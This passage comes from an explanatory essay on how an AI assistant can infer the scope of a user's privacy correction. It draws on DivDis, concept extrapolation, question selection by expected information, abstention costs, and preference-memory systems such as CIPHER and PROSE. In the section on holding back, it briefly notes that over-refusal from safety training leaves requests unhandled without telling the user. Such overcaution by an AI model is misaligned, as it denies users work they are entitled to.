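| Store the incident and look it up later | The assistant may apply it in the wrong situations, or fail to find it in the right ones |
| Summarise later verdicts as principles | The summary may leave out a detail that decided a case |

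### Training predictors that disagree

Ordinary training produces one predictor even when several fit the data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives a medical example. In one collection of chest X-rays, many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain in place to treat it. A network trained on these images can learn to look for the drain, and it will then do worse on patients who haven't been treated yet.

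The DivDis method trains one network with several outputs, called *heads*. Every head has to label the training data correctly. The heads also make predictions about unlabelled data from the setting where people will use the network, and the training penalises any statistical dependence between these predictions. Suppose the labelled photographs show only cows on grass and camels on sand, while the unlabelled ones include cows on sand. One head can then learn to recognise the animal and another the background.

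The penalty for a pair of heads is the *mutual information* of their predictions,

sum over all *a* and *b* of P(*a*, *b*) × log[P(*a*, *b*) ÷ (P(*a*) × P(*b*))],

where P(*a*, *b*) is the share of unlabelled cases in which one head predicts *a* and the other predicts *b*. It is zero when one head's prediction gives no clue to the other's. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because a head could look at the same feature as its neighbour and always give the opposite answer.

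After training, the program ranks the unlabelled cases by how much the heads' predictions differ. A person labels the top few, and the program keeps the head that got the most of them right. In the example, labelling one cow on sand would be enough to choose between the heads.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. They scored each method on its worst combination of bird and background. DivDis scored 82.4 per cent with two heads, while two independently trained networks scored 34.8 per cent. Using extra labels to pick the better of the two networks raised their score only to 36.0 per cent, so most of the gain came from training the heads to differ. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis also beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128 labels.

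DivDis greatly reduces the number of further labels a learner needs, but in these tests it started with a whole collection of labelled photographs. It also needs unlabelled cases in which the competing features predict different labels. The household assistant could find some among the day's requests, but its three principles are also a problem because they are nested, each forbidding whatever the narrower ones do. Predictions from nested principles are always statistically dependent, unless one of the principles covers all of the unlabelled cases or none of them. The penalty would therefore push the heads towards unrelated features, such as what the disclosure contains and who is in the room. To keep a broad and a narrow version of the same principle, the assistant would need another measure of difference, or a language model that wrote out the candidates.

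### Extending a concept when its features separate

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, describes a related approach in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. In his terms, *model splintering* happens when the features or concepts behind a goal break down in new circumstances, and *concept extrapolation* is extending the goal to those circumstances.

In his example, an AI gets its reward from images. Images of smiling people have "happy" written on them and the others have "sad", so the AI has no need to distinguish the face from the word. Later the AI becomes able to change the text, so it can produce a miserable face marked "happy". It should then notice that the two features no longer go together and propose several candidates for what the reward meant, one based on faces and another on text.

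Unlabelled data help determine which candidates are worth considering. Armstrong imagines images with one digit above another, where two zeros are labelled "zero" and two ones are labelled "one". People see two features, the upper digit and the lower, but every curve of each digit would also distinguish the two labels. Unlabelled images with a zero above a one give the learner reason to treat the upper and lower digits as separate features, and digits whose left and right halves don't match give it reason to separate those halves.

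Some concepts can be extended to new cases in only one sensible way, as when a car in a new colour still counts as a car. Others can be extended in several ways. The everyday idea of temperature, for example, gave rise both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warm people feel. Armstrong says no theory shows that extrapolation must work or must fail for human values, and he considers the question mainly experimental. His mathematical formulation is so general that he can easily construct examples of both outcomes.

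In 2026 Armstrong restated the problem as *value generalisation*. He argues that an AI can test its beliefs about the world against what happens, but no such test shows whether it has correctly extended "suffering" to a new kind of mind. He wants AI systems to have an explicit mechanism for recognising that a situation is unfamiliar, choosing the features that matter, and then weighing them. He thinks language models are already good at the weighing. They are easier to mislead about which features matter, because a description that leaves out the central fact can reverse the verdict. His restatement is a research plan and does not yet include test results.

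One reply is that more capable models will fill the gap without any special mechanism. Models keep getting better at describing situations, and their training text contains a great deal about what people object to and why. Chan's finding that larger models relied more on the predictive feature also fits this view. Armstrong answers that new situations keep producing new failures even as engineers patch the old ones, and that a model may understand what people would want without acting on it. He admits that both sides can read this history as support for their view.

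I think the reply is partly right for a learner with one case. A more capable model can start with better candidates and more accurate priors. But two users can make the same complaint with different principles in mind, and no model, however capable, can distinguish them from the complaint alone, so the assistant needs to learn something else about its user.

### Choosing the next question

The assistant could ask her. After one complaint about a private message, its probabilities for the three principles were 0.81, 0.16 and 0.03, or exactly 25/31, 5/31 and 1/31. Each principle predicts a definite answer to any question about a new situation. The information the assistant can expect from a question is therefore the *entropy* of the answer, a measure of how uncertain the answer is:

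expected information = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the user will say "wrong". The result is in bits, and one bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin.

| Situation to ask about | Principles that predict "wrong" | *p* | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another private message | all three | 1 | 0 bits |
| A confidence that is not a message, such as the diagnosis | no confidences; no personal facts | 6/31 = 0.19 | 0.46 + 0.25 = 0.71 bits |
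| A harmless personal fact, such as the surname | no personal facts | 1/31 = 0.03 | 0.16 + 0.05 = 0.21 bits |

The assistant's uncertainty about the three principles is 0.83 bits, so asking about the diagnosis should remove most of it. If the user says that telling the guest would be acceptable, only the narrowest principle remains possible. If she says it would be wrong, the probability of the principle about confidences rises to 5/6 and that of the broadest rises to 1/6. The size principle doesn't apply to this step because the assistant, not the user, picked the situation.

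The advantage of the diagnosis question depends on the starting probabilities. If the assistant treated the original complaint as weakly sampled, each principle would have a probability of one third, and the diagnosis and surname questions would both be worth 0.92 bits. Careless answers also reduce the value of asking. If one answer in ten is wrong, random error accounts for 0.47 bits of the answer's entropy, and the two questions in the table yield 0.35 and 0.08 bits.

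The user's immediate needs and the burden of answering questions matter as well as information. With a courier waiting at the door, she would rather hear the question about her surname. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Bother Me Again?* that an assistant can complete every task correctly and still wear its user down with repeated questions and needless requests for confirmation.

### When to hold back

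In *selective prediction*, a learner may decline to judge a case. Its performance then consists of its *coverage* (the share of cases it decides) and its error rate on those cases. Requiring the learner to be more confident before it decides usually lowers both.

How confident the learner should be before acting depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the loss is 10 units for revealing something the user wanted kept private, 1 for withholding something harmless, and 0.5 for interrupting her with a question. If *p* is again the probability that the disclosure is wrong, the average loss is 10*p* for telling the listener and 1 − *p* for staying silent.

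| Disclosure | *p* | Tell | Stay silent | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another private message to a guest | 1 | 10 | **0** | 0.5 |
| The diagnosis to a guest | 0.19 | 1.9 | 0.8 | **0.5** |
| The surname to a courier | 0.03 | **0.3** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Given these losses, asking is the best choice whenever *p* is between 0.05 and 0.5. If the user is asleep, the assistant should say nothing about the diagnosis, even though it estimates an 81 per cent chance that she wouldn't mind. This caution is reasonable because a breach of confidence does so much more harm than silence. By its own estimate, though, the assistant will be withholding the information needlessly four times out of five.

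A learner that abstains leaves some cases for the user to decide, and its error rate alone doesn't show how many. ARIEL left about a quarter of the smart-home requests to the user. Safety training that leads to over-refusal also leaves requests unhandled, but without telling the user that there is something to decide.

The calculation also assumes that the true principle is on the list. All three candidates permit the assistant to unlock the front door for a guest, but only because none of them is about doors, so their agreement is not a good reason for confidence. The assistant should therefore be careful with cases very different from the one the user judged, even when every candidate gives the same answer. This precaution can fail too, because how different a case is depends on which features the assistant compares.

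### Looking up an earlier correction

The assistant can also postpone the decision about scope. It stores the correction together with its circumstances and consults it when something similar comes up. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, built a system of this kind, CIPHER, for a writing assistant whose user edits its drafts:

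1. When the user changes a draft, a language model suggests a preference that would explain the changes, such as "bullet points".
2. The program stores this preference with a numerical representation of the document that the user was working on.
3. For a new document, it finds the most similar earlier ones, merges their preferences into one description and adds this to the prompt.

If the user changes almost nothing, CIPHER stores the preference it had just used, since the draft was evidently satisfactory.

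Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER with a simulated user, played by GPT-4, who wanted different styles for different sources. For example, news articles had to become playful stories for children, and Wikipedia pages brief bullet points. CIPHER had no access to the documents' sources. The table gives the number of tokens the user inserted, deleted or replaced over 200 tasks, averaged over three runs.

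| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One general preference inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five most similar past edits, shown in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, using the most similar document | 33,926 | 10,781 |
| CIPHER, using the five most similar | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The user's true preference, supplied in advance | 6,573 | 1,851 |

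Measuring similarity another way reduced the figure for emails to 8,391, so the best versions of CIPHER cut editing by 31 per cent for summaries and 73 per cent for emails. Inferring one general preference from every edit produced worse summaries than learning nothing, a clear case of over-extension. Given how much the runs varied, the nearest correction alone did about as well as the nearest five, so for this user finding the right past case mattered more than consulting several.

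However, the test was lenient. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* that four of the five summary styles included a word such as "short", "brief" or "concise", so a preference retrieved from the wrong source could still help. The simulated user also left any acceptable draft alone, so a passable draft looked as good as an excellent one.

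Their own system, PROSE, learns from texts that the user wrote without help. It drafts a text from its current description of the user's preferences, compares the draft with the user's version and revises the description, repeating this until the two match or it reaches a limit. It then splits the description into parts, such as "uses emojis" and "uses alliteration", scores each part against earlier texts by the same user and deletes those with little support. On a new benchmark designed to avoid the faults of Gao's, PROSE improved writing quality by 33 per cent over CIPHER. Combining PROSE with the user's actual texts in the prompt worked up to 9 per cent better than using the texts alone, which is a reason to keep the original case as well as what the learner infers from it. But the check against earlier texts can't help a learner that has only one text.

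The memory most similar to the current situation is not always the best one to retrieve. If a guest asks about the user's health, a stored chat about finding a new doctor is closer in topic than the complaint about the private message, but the complaint is better evidence of what she would want. *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (2026) describes a method that ranks memories by how useful they are as evidence. With a small Qwen model, it averaged 84.94 across several benchmarks, against 65.64 for the best rival method and 64.09 for putting the whole history in the prompt. The advantage was smaller where users had stated their preferences outright. *Promptile* (2026) proposes adjusting the ranking through use. A stored preference would lose priority in situations where the user keeps rejecting it, and if she rewrote it, her version would replace the original.

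The most demanding test gives less encouraging results. Li, Chen and colleagues simulated four users over 99 sessions each, covering four months of work and private life. The users had preferences about matters such as when the assistant should act without asking. About a third of these preferences differed between work and home, and a few changed during that time. The users never stated them, so the assistant had to infer them from reactions to its behaviour. Li and colleagues tested four memory arrangements with four language models. Systems that retrieved relevant memories chose the right preference no more often than an assistant with no memory. Keeping the memory in files worked better, but the assistant then applied preferences from one part of the user's life to the other. Even when given the correct preference, models often followed their default behaviour instead.

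An edited draft shows exactly what the user wanted, while a curt reply shows only that something was wrong. This difference may explain much of the gap between these results and Gao's. The household assistant's single complaint falls between the two, because it identifies which act was wrong but not why.

### Turning later verdicts into principles

Once the user has judged a dozen incidents, the assistant can try to summarise them. *Inverse Constitutional AI*, the procedure described earlier for deriving principles from labelled pairs of texts, included a test of whether the principles carry information that the model did not already have. The researchers reversed people's choices, so that the less popular text in each pair was labelled as the better one. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels on 27 per cent of new pairs without any principles, and on 66 per cent with principles derived from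 65 labelled pairs. The list was not noticeably better in a larger experiment that derived it from 324 pairs, where agreement was 34 per cent without principles and 61 per cent with them.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* also reports principles for two individual users, based on 9 and 12 choices. Each user's principles helped a model reproduce that user's choices but not the other's. The researchers had too few choices to set any aside, so they could not test whether the principles predicted new ones.

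The main advantage of a written list is that people can read it and object. In one dataset, a principle favouring numbered lists matched people's choices in 73 per cent of the pairs where it applied, and a developer might not want a model to copy that preference. Likewise, if the household assistant had concluded "say nothing while guests are present", its user could correct this before it caused trouble. But she would be correcting a guess about her reasons, because a principle can fit every choice a person made without having influenced any of them.

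A principle can also be interpreted in more than one way. Clifford and colleagues had different models apply the same principle to the same pair of texts. When both models considered the principle relevant, they favoured the same text only about 72 per cent of the time. A single model run twice made the same choice about 81 per cent of the time. The researchers then rewrote weak principles using examples where those principles had succeeded and failed. This raised the accuracy of a simple majority vote among the principles from 60.7 to 64.6 per cent, almost level with the 65.5 per cent that a language model achieved with the same list. The rewriting hardly changed how often different models agreed about what a principle meant.

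Since even the improved lists got about a third of the choices wrong, the assistant should keep the original verdicts alongside any principle it derives from them. When the user rewords a principle, the assistant can check the new version against her earlier judgements. Clifford and colleagues suggest flagging the cases where the answer depends on who applies the principles, so that people can look at them more closely. Those are also good cases for the household assistant to ask about next.
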